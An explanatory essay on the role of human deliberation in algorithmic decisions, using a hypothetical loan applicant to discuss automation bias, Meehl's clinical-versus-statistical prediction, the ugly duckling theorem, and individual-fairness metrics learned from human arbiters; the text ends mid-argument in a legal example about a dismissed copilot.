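# Human deliberation in algorithmic decisions: decision support compared with full automation

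## From advice to full automation: how people and algorithms share a decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make decisions about people or to help a person make them. Banks use it for loans, courts for bail, welfare offices for benefits, hospitals for diagnosis, and employers for screening job applications. In decision support, an algorithm gives a score, ranking or recommendation, and a person makes the decision. In full automation, the algorithm's output takes effect without a person considering the case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates the first with a bank employee who consults an AI credit assessment when deciding on a loan, and the second with a spam filter that sorts e-mail without human supervision.

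Many systems fall somewhere between decision support and full automation, and these are usually called "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that this phrase leaves out the most important details: whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for approval, what the people involved can see, and when they can intervene. These details vary a lot between arrangements, as a single loan application shows.

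### One application, five arrangements

Ana, a hypothetical applicant, asks a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. Her file shows six years with the same employer, moderate debts and three missed card payments last spring. It does not show that she spent that spring in hospital or that she is now back at work on full pay, though she has letters to prove both.

In the first case, the bank uses no algorithm. A loan officer reads the file, meets Ana, asks about the spring and decides. The officer may consider anything Ana says or shows, but irrelevant factors, such as the officer's headache, may also affect the decision. A colleague might decide the same application differently.

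Now the bank adds an algorithm as adviser. A model estimates Ana's chance of default at 30% and recommends refusal, but nothing happens until the officer acts. She sees the score, the file and, if she asks, the letters. According to Wilson and colleagues, one of the basic design choices is whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human contribution. An officer who has already read "refuse" may never ask about the spring, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Software can also shape the decision well before the score. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) splits a decision process into a moderator, which frames the question and moves the process along, a generator, which builds the possible solutions, and a decider, which picks one. Each can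 be human, automated or mixed. Ana's officer may make the final choice after software has already settled which applications reach her desk and which loan terms she can offer.

Under the next arrangement, the algorithm decides unless a person objects. Ana's refusal sits in a queue and goes out at five o'clock. The officer sees a list with a name, a score and an outcome on each line. To learn about the hospital, she would have to pick Ana's line out of several hundred, open the file and telephone Ana. Meyer (2024) notes in *Doing AI* that an algorithm can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a person needs several minutes to deliberate over one. At five minutes each, an officer can review twelve an hour. For the applicants whose files she never opens, the decision is fully automated. It is a separate question whether a glance at the list would amount to "meaningful human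 involvement", the legal standard that separates a human decision from one taken solely by automated means.

Suppose instead that the refusal takes effect at once and a person reviews it only on request. If Ana asks, the reviewer may see more than the officer with the queue did, because Ana will send the letters herself. But she has to know that she can ask, work out what went wrong and find the time. Requests also come only from people the bank refused, because those it wrongly approved have no reason to complain.

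Under full automation, nobody considers the application. Ana can only fill in the fields on the form, and none of them covers hospitals. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes an absurd result of this kind. An automated system for allocating state-provided carers included a question about foot problems. Because one person was an amputee, the assessor who visited entered that they had none.

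People shape the outcome even here. They chose the data, the quantity to predict and how the result is used, and Meyer treats the whole system as a chain of such human decisions. But they made those choices for applicants in general, before Ana applied. Bellenguez and colleagues write that designers build these tools for generic cases, and that problems arise when circumstances change but the input data do not reflect the change.

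### How a model treats a new case

The 30% came from the bank's records of past borrowers, which show their incomes, debts and missed payments, and whether they repaid. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing risk assessment in criminal courts in *Man and Machine*, describe training a model as fitting many versions of a function to records like these and keeping the one with the smallest prediction error. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* sets out the inference behind a medical risk score in three steps that also apply to lending: a share n of the patients with features X have the condition, this patient has features X, and so the probability that this patient has the condition is n.

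Few past borrowers will match Ana in every field, so the model has to handle near matches. A points formula, the kind behind most court risk scores, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, so two people with quite different files are treated alike if their totals match. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone on the same final branch that branch's past default rate. Both methods give similar outputs to cases with similar recorded features, and how much each feature counts depends on how well it predicted the outcome in the past.

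What a model learns also depends on which outcome the records label. A bank can train a model on who repaid or on whom its officers approved, and the second model copies the officers. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example from the 1980s, when a British medical school built a program from its old admission files. The program disadvantaged women and applicants with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors had.

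For people whose recorded features are identical, simple algebra gives the best possible forecast. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, works it out as follows. Take everyone with the same recorded features x, and let q be the share of them who defaulted. They must all get the same forecast p, because nothing in the data tells them apart. Score the forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment (statisticians call this the Brier score, and lower is better). The group's average score is

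q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p².

Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero when p = q, so the best forecast for each member is the group's default rate. If the future resembles the past, nobody restricted to the same facts can do better on average, however experienced they are.

### What a person can add, and what a person can spoil

A person may have something to offer when they and the algorithm do not have the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X) and the human's as g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the two ways of turning information into a prediction. X is the recorded features. U is unrecorded information that the person can learn but the algorithm does not receive; their courtroom examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. The term ε is noise, meaning influences such as fatigue that carry no information about the case.

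An example with invented numbers shows how these terms work against each other. Before it had a model, the bank lent to 100 people whose recorded features matched Ana's exactly, and 30 of them defaulted. The best f(X) is therefore 0.30 for each, and a bank that refuses anyone above 0.20 will refuse Ana. But 20 of the 100 had missed payments because of an illness they had recovered from before applying, and only 2 of those 20 defaulted, compared with 28 of the other 80. An officer who finds out about the illness can forecast 0.10 for borrowers who, like Ana, had been ill, and 0.35 for the rest. Ana then gets the loan, but the bank's average squared error falls only from 0.21 to 0.20.

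Now suppose the officer's moods also shift her forecasts, ten points up on some days and ten points down on others, for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Random swings add their square to the average error, so hers rises by 0.10², or 0.01, and returns to 0.21. Although she has the decisive fact about every borrower in the group and weighs it correctly, over the hundred she does no better than the formula, which lacks that fact.

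A person can also improve on the model by using a better g, one that handles the same recorded facts more sensibly. This is possible only when f is worse than the best available rule, as it often is in practice. Recht lists the usual faults: too few or too many features, missing data, and rules that become outdated because populations change faster than anyone updates the formula. If the bank's formula counts "no missed payments" in favour of someone who has never borrowed, an officer who treats that entry as no evidence either way is using a better function.

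Neither advantage is permanent. The bank could retrain the formula or add a field for illness. Language models can process the free text of health records, as Recht notes, and could presumably read Ana's letters too. So U is whatever a particular system does not receive at a particular time, and some of it will later become part of X.

Using a person and an algorithm together raises a further difficulty, because the person must combine the score with her own view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates cases in which the advice improves human decisions, cases in which it makes them worse, and cases in which the machine should replace the person. The hoped-for result is complementarity, where the two together do better than either alone. In the paper's model, much depends on overlap, the extent to which the person and the algorithm draw on the same information.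 When overlap is high, assistance is never the best choice, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. The model assumes that people show correlation neglect, which means they treat two opinions as independent even when both rest on the same facts. An officer who is worried by Ana's three missed payments, and then more worried because the score is bad, may have counted the same payments twice.

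### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing formulas with experts by the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. According to Recht, Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Of 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then used the records of 1,000 men to compare his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists thought a man was safe to release, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the points. When they expected a parole violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the points. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a forecast for every man.

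In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected comparisons of expert judgement with statistical rules and concluded that the rules were seldom worse and often better. Later reviews had similar results. Recht reports that in the 136 comparisons Grove and colleagues assembled in 2000, the mechanical method won by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the clinicians won clearly in under 6%. A recent trial, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, fits this pattern. Clinicians and a machine-learning model forecast which patients would stop injuring themselves. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and adding the clinicians' forecasts to the model did not improve it.

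Meehl's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerned questions with a short list of possible answers, where the data suited a formula and people and the formula had the same data. The claim does not apply where those conditions fail. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of world politics, where people still make most forecasts because the data are hard to quantify and nobody can say for certain which past events form the right comparison group.

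Meehl also gave the best-known exception. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the forecast to almost zero. In this literature, a "broken leg" is a rare and decisive fact that the formula leaves out, as Ana's hospital stay may be.

The standard reply is that people see too many broken legs. Suppose the officer in the earlier example approves any of the 100 borrowers who has a convincing story about the missed payments. The 20 who had been ill all have one, but so do 40 others, who default at the ordinary 35%. Of the 60 people she approves, 16 default. Although a third of her overrides rest on a real broken leg, they fail as a policy because the default rate is nearly 27%, well above the bank's limit of 20%.

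Meehl therefore proposed counting how often a clinician who insists that a case is different turns out to be right. If the clinician's record is worse than the table's, Meehl would ignore the clinician: "always the actuary will have the final word". The clinician's confidence can't replace this count. In the self-injury trial, clinicians' confidence showed no association with their accuracy, though with about 130 patients the trial could have missed a modest one.

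This is hard to fault as a test of forecasts, but it depends on everyone having agreed to judge by averages. Recht calls the contest rigged because the group rate wins almost by definition once the score is an average over groups with the same data. The person affected by the decision may care more about the single case. The psychologist Gordon Allport had gone further in 1942, arguing that a delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of that one life, never on frequencies in a population. That argument goes too far. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied a decade later that if every patient is unique, doctors have no basis for treatment either, since they too choose a remedy by how earlier patients fared, even if there were only a handful.

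Hill's point applies to the loan officer as much as to the model, because both make similarity judgements. Each judges that Ana is enough like certain earlier borrowers to be treated as they were. The model groups her with people who missed three payments, and the officer groups her with people who fell ill and recovered. Once somebody has thought of both groupings, counting defaults can show which forecasts better, but not whether a bank ought to hold an illness against anyone. People can also address that second question when they deliberate, meaning that they weigh reasons for and against a decision, because those reasons can include reasons to change which similarities count as relevant.

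## Why two cases are alike only by some standard of relevance

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the American philosopher Goodman (1972) called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He argued that calling two things similar says nothing until one names a respect in which they are similar, and that the word "similar" then adds nothing. On this view, the question of whether Ana is more like the borrowers who missed three payments or more like those who fell ill and recovered has no answer as it stands. If the bank knows that Ana and another borrower both missed payments, it learns nothing more from being told that they are therefore alike.

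Counting the properties two things share doesn't measure how alike they are overall. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001, and so on without end. Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting also fails when the number of fields is limited, as it is in a bank's records.

### The ugly duckling theorem

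Suppose a bank records whether each borrower missed payments last year and whether they were ill. These two yes-or-no facts give four types of borrower, and one person can represent each type.

| Borrower | Missed payments | Was ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes |
| Dan | no | no |

A predicate is anything the bank can say about a borrower using these two facts. Predicates that fit exactly the same types count as one, so each predicate is defined by the types it fits. A predicate either fits or doesn't fit each of the four types, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one that fits everybody and one that fits nobody.

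Ana and Ben share four of the predicates: "missed payments", "missed payments or was ill", "missed payments or was not ill", and "missed payments or did not", which fits everyone. Ana and Dan differ on both facts but also share four: "missed payments and was ill, or neither", "missed payments or was not ill", "was ill or missed no payments", and the one that fits everyone. Every other pair shares four too, because a predicate that fits both members of a pair can include or leave out each of the remaining two types, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. With n types, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Counting differences does not distinguish the pairs either, because in every pair four predicates fit only the first member and four fit only the second. Watanabe named the theorem after Andersen's ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

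The predicate "was ill or missed no payments" fits everyone except people like Ben, who missed payments with no illness to explain it. It looks contrived, as some of the others do, but a loan officer would call it "no unexplained arrears". An officer who sympathises with Ana uses this category when she groups Ana with customers who have never missed a payment.

The bank can't avoid choosing a standard of relevance by counting only the answers on its form, because somebody chose the questions. On the form above, Ana differs from Carla in one answer and from Dan in two. Suppose the form instead asked whether the borrower missed payments and whether missed payments and illness went together (both or neither). It would hold the same information, since each set of answers can be worked out from the other, but Ana would differ from Dan in one answer and from Carla in two. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological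 Relativity*, grouped the ugly duckling with "grue", Goodman's invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. What looks simple, and so what looks alike, depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

Hardly anyone concludes from this that all things are equally alike. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls that conclusion absurd and asks which premise to reject. One option is to recognise only a short list of genuine properties, but Blumson argues that one influential version of the list leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other at all. Blumson instead keeps the properties and gives more weight to those that are more natural or important. Goodman had already objected that importance "is a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context".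 Blumson's answer may well work for swans and ducklings, since biology gives reasons to prefer some groupings, but nothing in nature settles how much an illness should excuse a missed payment.

### Where the weights come from

The psychologist Amos Tversky built shifting weights into a model of human similarity judgements in 1977. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, give Tversky's contrast model as

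Sim(i, j) = a f(I ∩ J) − b f(I − J) − c f(J − I).

Here I and J are the sets of features of the things i and j. I ∩ J contains the features they share, I − J those that only i has, and J − I those that only j has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out to the person judging. The numbers a, b and c, each zero or more, set how much shared and unshared features count in the task.

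Three borrowers are described only by what happened to them: Ana missed payments and was ill, Ben missed payments, and Carla was ill. A debt collector might give missed payments a weight of 3 and illness a weight of 1. If a, b and c are all 1, Ana's similarity to Ben is then 3 − 1 = 2, and her similarity to Carla is 1 − 3 = −2. For a hospital social worker with the opposite weights, Ana's similarity is −2 to Ben and 2 to Carla.

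In the model, likeness can also depend on the direction of the comparison. "Butchers are like surgeons" flatters butchers, while "surgeons are like butchers" insults surgeons. Experiments have found such asymmetries in plain similarity judgements too, though Hahn and Chater describe the effects found by 1998 as fairly small.

Work of this kind partly answers Goodman, because it suggests that human similarity judgements follow patterns. But Hahn and Chater point out that neither Tversky's model nor its main rival, which represents things as points in a space, explains which features enter a comparison or how they get their weights. Even a complete explanation would describe only how people weigh features, and a bank also needs to know how it should weigh them.

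Lawyers know this gap from the maxim "treat like cases alike". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1961 that it "must remain an empty form" until someone establishes which resemblances and differences are relevant. *Analogical Reasoning* (McMahon and Bonneau, 2017), a guide for law students, quotes Hart and adds the example of a guest who promises a fruit dish for dessert and brings a tomato torte. A tomato resembles a blueberry in having seeds, but tastes more like a carrot. Taste matters more at a dinner party, and seeds matter more in an agricultural study. The purpose of the comparison supplies the standard of relevance, which determines which resemblances and differences count for the decision. The dinner guests can settle on a standard easily because they agree on what dessert is for. People disagree much more about whether a lender should only predict repayment or should also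 avoid punishing applicants for bad luck.

### Individual fairness

Programmers can write a standard of relevance into an algorithm by giving every pair of people a distance. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed this because they found fairness between groups too weak on its own. A college can admit the right share of each group by vetting one group's applicants carefully and picking from the other at random, which is hardly fair to the strong applicants it passes over. Their alternative, individual fairness, requires that for every two people x and y

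D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the decision procedure. It gives each person a set of probabilities, so Mx might be "admit 90%, reject 10%". D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The similarity metric, d, measures how far apart two people are for the purposes of a decision. In the simplest version it runs from 0, for people who are alike in every relevant respect, to 1. The formula means that the difference in how the algorithm treats two people may not be greater than the relevant difference between them.

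Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Applicants x and y have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but y's family is less wealthy. The college considers wealth irrelevant, so the metric ignores it and d(x, y) = 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions nevertheless gives x a 0.9 chance of admission and y only 0.7. One way to calculate D is to add up the differences in probability over all the outcomes and halve the total:

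D = ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2.

That is twenty times the permitted difference, so the condition fails. The condition does not determine the remedy, because either raising y to 0.89 or lowering x to 0.71 would satisfy it.

Dwork and colleagues leave that choice to the decision-maker, who assigns a loss to each outcome for each person. A computer then finds the procedure that satisfies the condition with the least loss. The bank can still pursue accurate predictions, but only within limits that somebody has set for other reasons. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it "public and open to discussion and continual refinement".

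The metric can draw on facts that the algorithm never receives, which makes it useful for audits. Suppose illness counts as an almost complete excuse under the metric, so that Ana is 0.02 from Carla, but the bank's model receives only payment data. An auditor will notice the unfairness to Ana if Carla's chance of a loan is much better than hers. But the model receives the same data for Ana and Ben, so it can bring Ana's chance within 0.02 of Carla's only by doing the same for Ben. To treat Ana and Ben differently, the bank needs to know about Ana's illness.

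Sharp cut-offs cause a different problem. Fleisher reports a 2018 argument by Johnson and Jordan that the requirement to treat like cases alike, once expressed as a distance, forbids rules such as a minimum driving age. Two people born a day either side of the limit are almost identical, but only one is allowed a licence, so D = 1. The requirement also forbids the bank's rule of refusing anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. If neighbouring applicants are 0.01 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 0.01, so it takes at least 100 steps to get from certain refusal to certain approval, and everyone in between faces a lottery.

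Many people would think the age limit fairer than the lottery, since everyone can know it in advance and nobody has to plead. A defender of individual fairness could declare 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds to be far apart, but then the metric just repeats the rule it was supposed to check. Fleisher reports that Johnson and Jordan also considered weaker versions of the maxim that don't use distances, and found them too weak to contribute much to justice.

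### Asking people for the distances

Everything now depends on d, which has to be defined for every pair of applicants, and a thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs. Dwork and colleagues considered asking an expert panel about some of the pairs and wondered how few would be enough. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) turned the idea into a procedure.

Ilvento calls the panel members human fairness arbiters. They know the task, have no explicit biases and answer honestly. A company comparing applicants for junior software jobs, for example, might ask personnel staff, managers and engineers who also understand how a candidate's background affects a CV. The arbiters do not have to explain their answers. Ilvento expects them to find it fairly easy to answer "is a closer to b or to c?" but very hard to answer "how far is a from b?", because people are not used to producing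 consistent numbers. The procedure therefore uses as few of the hard questions as possible.

The procedure starts by choosing one person as a reference point, say an applicant called Rosa. The arbiters answer easy questions that rank everyone else by distance from her. Each answer halves the range of places where the next person might belong, so about ten answers place one person among a thousand. The arbiters then answer a few hard questions, which give numerical distances for some points in the ranking. If Ana is 0.30 from Rosa and Ben is 0.45, the procedure puts Ana and Ben 0.15 apart.

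Their true distance may be larger, just as towns 30 and 45 kilometres from London can lie on opposite sides of it, but it cannot be smaller. An underestimate is safe for individual fairness because it only tightens the limit on unequal treatment, but it can do harm by forcing the algorithm to treat very different people identically. Two people who have nothing in common except their distance from Rosa, for example, will get a distance of zero. Ilvento therefore combines the results from several reference people, then trains a model to estimate distances for people the arbiters never saw.

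The main results assume that arbiters agree with one another, answer consistently and do not change their minds during the questioning. A relaxed version lets them reply "too close to call" and make small errors in their numbers.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, used the records of 200 Florida defendants, including their scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that helps US judges decide on bail. Twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury rated each defendant's likelihood of committing another crime within two years, on a five-point scale, and said whether they would grant bail. The researchers derived distances between defendants from the ratings of 140 of them and tested the distances on the other 60. The learned distances reproduced the order of the participants' ratings clearly better than plain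 differences between the recorded features, but were only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. When the researchers used COMPAS's own scores instead of the human ratings, the gain was small. On the broadest set of comparisons, the learned distances got 38% or 39% wrong and the plain ones got 40% wrong, while guessing would get about half wrong.

It is doubtful that these distances measure fairness at all. Nobody asked the participants which defendants they considered alike. Two of the three methods counted defendants as similar if they had received the same risk rating, which makes predicted risk the standard of relevance by construction. The participants also earned a bonus when their bail decisions matched what the defendants later did, which gave them a reason to treat the decisions as predictions. Someone who believed that two equally risky defendants deserved different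 treatment, perhaps because one had small children, could not express that belief in the metric.

The bail decisions suggest that people can differ widely on whom to release even at the same estimated level of risk. Of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, participants would have released 19% on average, but the most lenient would have released 77% and the strictest none. This does not contradict Ilvento's assumption that arbiters agree, because two people can agree on who resembles whom and still set different thresholds for bail. It does mean that a shared metric would not have led participants to the same decisions.

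A newer method needs no hard questions and tolerates mistakes. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet queries, which ask whether person i is more similar to j or to k. They assume that the true distance has the form

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where x and y now stand for two people's lists of recorded features and K is a table of weights. In the simplest case one squares the difference in each feature, multiplies it by that feature's weight, adds up the results and takes the square root. A feature with a weight of zero is irrelevant. (Other entries in K allow features to count in combination.) K is thus a standard of relevance in numerical form, and the method tries to recover it from the answers.

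Arbiters can be wrong, but the method assumes that they are wrong mostly on close calls. The probability that an arbiter picks k as the closer person is

exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

If the squared distance is 2 to j and 1 to k, the arbiter correctly picks k 73% of the time. If it is 4 to j and 1 to k, the arbiter does so 95% of the time. The algorithm first roughly estimates all the distances from the pattern of answers, then adjusts K in small steps to make the observed answers as probable as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true K as the numbers of people and steps grow. They also trained classifiers to be fair by the estimated distances, and a measure of the classifiers' fairness changed by less than 1% when they switched to the true distances.

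The researchers had true distances to compare with because they generated K at random and simulated the answers with the formula above. No people took part, although some of the data described real people's employment, credit card defaults or diabetes. The tests on artificial data, with 120 imaginary people, used about half of all possible triplets. That is some 840,000 answers, which would take a panel nearly 1,200 hours at five seconds each, though the method may work with fewer. A harder question is whether people judge by any fixed K at all. With a fixed K, the distance from Ana to Ben always equals the distance from Ben to Ana, but Tversky's asymmetries suggest that human judgements are not always symmetric.

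### Fleisher's objections

A large panel can average out random mistakes, but not those that all its members make. Fleisher objects that arbiters may share biases they are unaware of. If most of them unknowingly mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names, the method will give weight to whatever features go with such names, and collecting more answers will only make the estimate of that weight more precise. Ilvento's arbiters are free of explicit biases, but they could still have unconscious ones like this. Fleisher's remedy is to check the results for groups as well, for example by comparing error rates between black and white defendants, since a bias may be visible only in the aggregate. This helps only with the groups that somebody thinks to check. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes the familiar complaint that such tests can miss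 people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

Even a perfect metric would not guarantee fair treatment. A college that rejects every applicant satisfies individual fairness, because D is zero for every pair. So does a court that adds the same unjustified amount to everyone's risk score. Fleisher argues that a rejected applicant who called the college's policy unfair, and not just wrong in some other way, would have a point. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone identically always passes, and they rely on the decision-maker to choose a more useful policy out of self-interest. Self-interest won't protect borrowers from a bank that gains by being too strict with everybody. Fleisher's examples show that individual fairness is not a complete definition of fairness, though it can serve as one constraint among others. Ana cannot learn whether 20% is a reasonable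 limit on risk by comparing herself with other borrowers.

Fleisher's next objection returns to Hart's point that treating like cases alike is an empty form. One university might use an algorithm that has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The preference predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another university might add points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as close to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can construct a metric by which it treats similar people similarly. Anyone choosing between the metrics has to judge when it is fair to take race into account, and the rule that similar people should be treated similarly doesn't settle that. Binns makes a similar point about two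 applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language. Whether they count as equally qualified is already partly an ethical question.

For the same reason, a distance metric made for another purpose may not be suitable for judging fairness. Dwork and colleagues mention that a fairness metric could start from a cardiology system that finds similar patients. Fleisher doubts that this system contains the moral judgements a fairness metric needs, since two patients can have the same heart condition but different claims on a scarce treatment.

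Defenders can accept all this and reply that the metric is a way to collect moral judgements and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, and it is a good one. An ordinary credit model derives its feature weights from past defaults, and nobody has to defend those weights. With a published metric, somebody at least has to choose the weights where others can object.

But Fleisher also doubts that suitable weights always exist. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the admission test, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee cannot decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should settle it, yet a reasonable committee might remain undecided. Let A be an ideal student, B Bridget, C Claire, and C+ Claire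 with her new score. Fleisher takes the committee's indecision to mean that d(A, B) = d(A, C) at first and d(A, B) = d(A, C+) later. But Claire has improved, so d(A, C+) must be smaller than d(A, C), and no three numbers can satisfy all of these conditions.

Ilvento's "too close to call" does not solve the problem, because Bridget and Claire are good in different ways rather than nearly the same. Fleisher considers replacing distances with a looser ranking, but this would put weaker limits on unequal treatment and would have to show Claire as tied with her improved self. A better reply is that the committee may be undecided because it is unsure how the two compare, not because they are equal. If its uncertainty is equivalent to 100 test points, another 20 will not remove it, even if exact distances exist. The committee would hesitate in the same way whether or not the values have a common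 measure, so the example alone cannot show that they lack one. Either way, the university has to choose. Whoever builds a metric fixes how much charity counts relative to science for every future applicant, while a committee can decide this one case and explain its choice to Bridget.

### Judging once or judging each case

There is a good argument for making such judgements once, when people build the metric. They can take their time, consult the people affected and settle what counts before they know who will benefit. The algorithm then applies the result the same way every day, unaffected by an officer's mood. If illness ought to excuse missed payments, writing that into the metric helps every borrower whose file records an illness, including those who would never think of sending letters, whereas an officer who excuses Ana helps only Ana. The officer also owes the next ill borrower the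 same treatment unless she can name a relevant difference, so her decision is a small step towards a general rule.

The arbiters, however, can compare people only as the file describes them. If the file has no field for illness, no number of triplet queries will produce a weight for illness. Binns argues that even an individually fair algorithm generalises, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. It therefore fails to deliver individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. More fields would make the groups of people with identical records smaller, but the algorithm would still judge people by group.

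Taken strictly, that requirement counts against the loan officer too, because she also relies on what she knows of earlier borrowers. The narrower difference is that when Ana mentions the hospital, the officer can start to compare borrowers in a respect nobody had considered before, while the fixed metric is limited to the respects it already contains.

A fixed metric also omits the reasons behind it, because triplet queries record only the arbiters' verdicts and not any deliberation that preceded them. Suppose that in 2019 a panel judged people with recent gaps in employment to be very different from people without them, because it took gaps as a sign of unreliability. A year later a pandemic closed whole industries. Anyone who knew the panel's reason could see that it no longer applied to many applicants, but K would contain only the weight given to gaps.

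Dwork and colleagues' "continual refinement" is meant to deal with changes like this, and it requires people to judge more than once, though not in every case. Where the recorded facts cover what matters and circumstances are stable, a well-made metric can stand in for many individual judgements. But if the metric leaves out something important, the decisions still look fair by its own distances, so the omission has to be found through an audit, a complaint or a person who looks at the case. If somebody reads Ana's letters and the bank responds by adding a field for illness and revising its distances, later borrowers in her position will benefit without having to argue.

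## What human deliberation is said to add, and the objections

A loan officer who reads Ana's letters may do four things that the bank's model does not. She learns that Ana was in hospital. She may decide that missed payments should count for less when an illness caused them. She can listen to Ana and explain the decision, and she can answer for it afterwards. People often defend all four together as "human judgement", but a person can do some without the others. A reviewer who never meets Ana can still read her letters, and a sympathetic officer with no authority can listen to her but can't change the decision. The four also call for different evidence. If the officer's overrides lose the bank money, that suggests she is poor at predicting repayment, but she might still be the right person to explain a refusal.

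### Finding facts outside the record

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that essential information can disappear when organisations turn people's lives into data. Like Ana's file, a database tends to record what people did but not why.

Other records are wrong. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one person looked into it.

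Huq finds the story troubling but doubts that it justifies a right to a human decision, because reviewers make mistakes of their own. Suppose a system refuses 200 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers look at every refusal. They reverse 30 of the 40 wrong refusals, but also 35 of the 160 correct ones. Thirty people in Taylor's position now get housing, but the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to 45.

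That total treats all mistakes as equally bad. A housing office might accept 35 undeserved places to rescue 30 families, but an office with few homes and a long waiting list might not. Somebody has to weigh the two kinds of mistake before anyone can tell from the numbers whether the reviewers helped.

Huq's main example is sentencing. Federal judges in the United States once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. When a court assigns cases at random, each judge gets roughly the same mix, so facts that the guidelines ignored can't explain why one judge's sentences are longer on average than another's. A harsh judge and a lenient one might still each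 be good at distinguishing among their own defendants. Huq also cites studies of probation officers whose overrides made forecasts of reoffending less accurate than the unadjusted scores.

Huq would rather improve the machines and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Better records and models would also help people who never find a conscientious official. But someone first has to notice that a record is wrong, and Huq concedes that agencies may have financial reasons not to correct it.

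To find out whether officials learn anything useful from looking further, researchers would have to compare people with identical recorded features and check whether the officials' decisions distinguish those whose outcomes later differ. Average accuracy may not show this, because noise in the decisions can cancel out what the officials learn, as the officer's moods did in the lending example.

### Deciding what counts: the copilot who would not fly

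An official can know every fact about a case and still not know which ones matter. Lawyers have this problem whenever they argue from precedent. *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2001) gives an example based on a real dispute.

In one US state, employers may dismiss people for any reason or none, but the courts have made exceptions for employees who refuse to commit a crime, claim compensation after an injury at work, or help the police investigate the employer. The courts have allowed dismissals for smoking on the premises, for reporting a bank's possible breaches of regulations to a credit bureau, and for campaigning outside work for candidates the employer dislikes. Now an airline dismisses a copilot for refusing to fly a plane the copilot believes is unsafe.

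The copilot's lawyer starts with a source case, such as one in which a court protected an employee whose firm fired her for refusing to commit perjury. The lawyer then needs a principle that explains the ruling. One candidate is that nobody should lose a job for refusing to put other people at risk. Flying an unsafe plane would also put people at risk, so by this principle the copilot should win.

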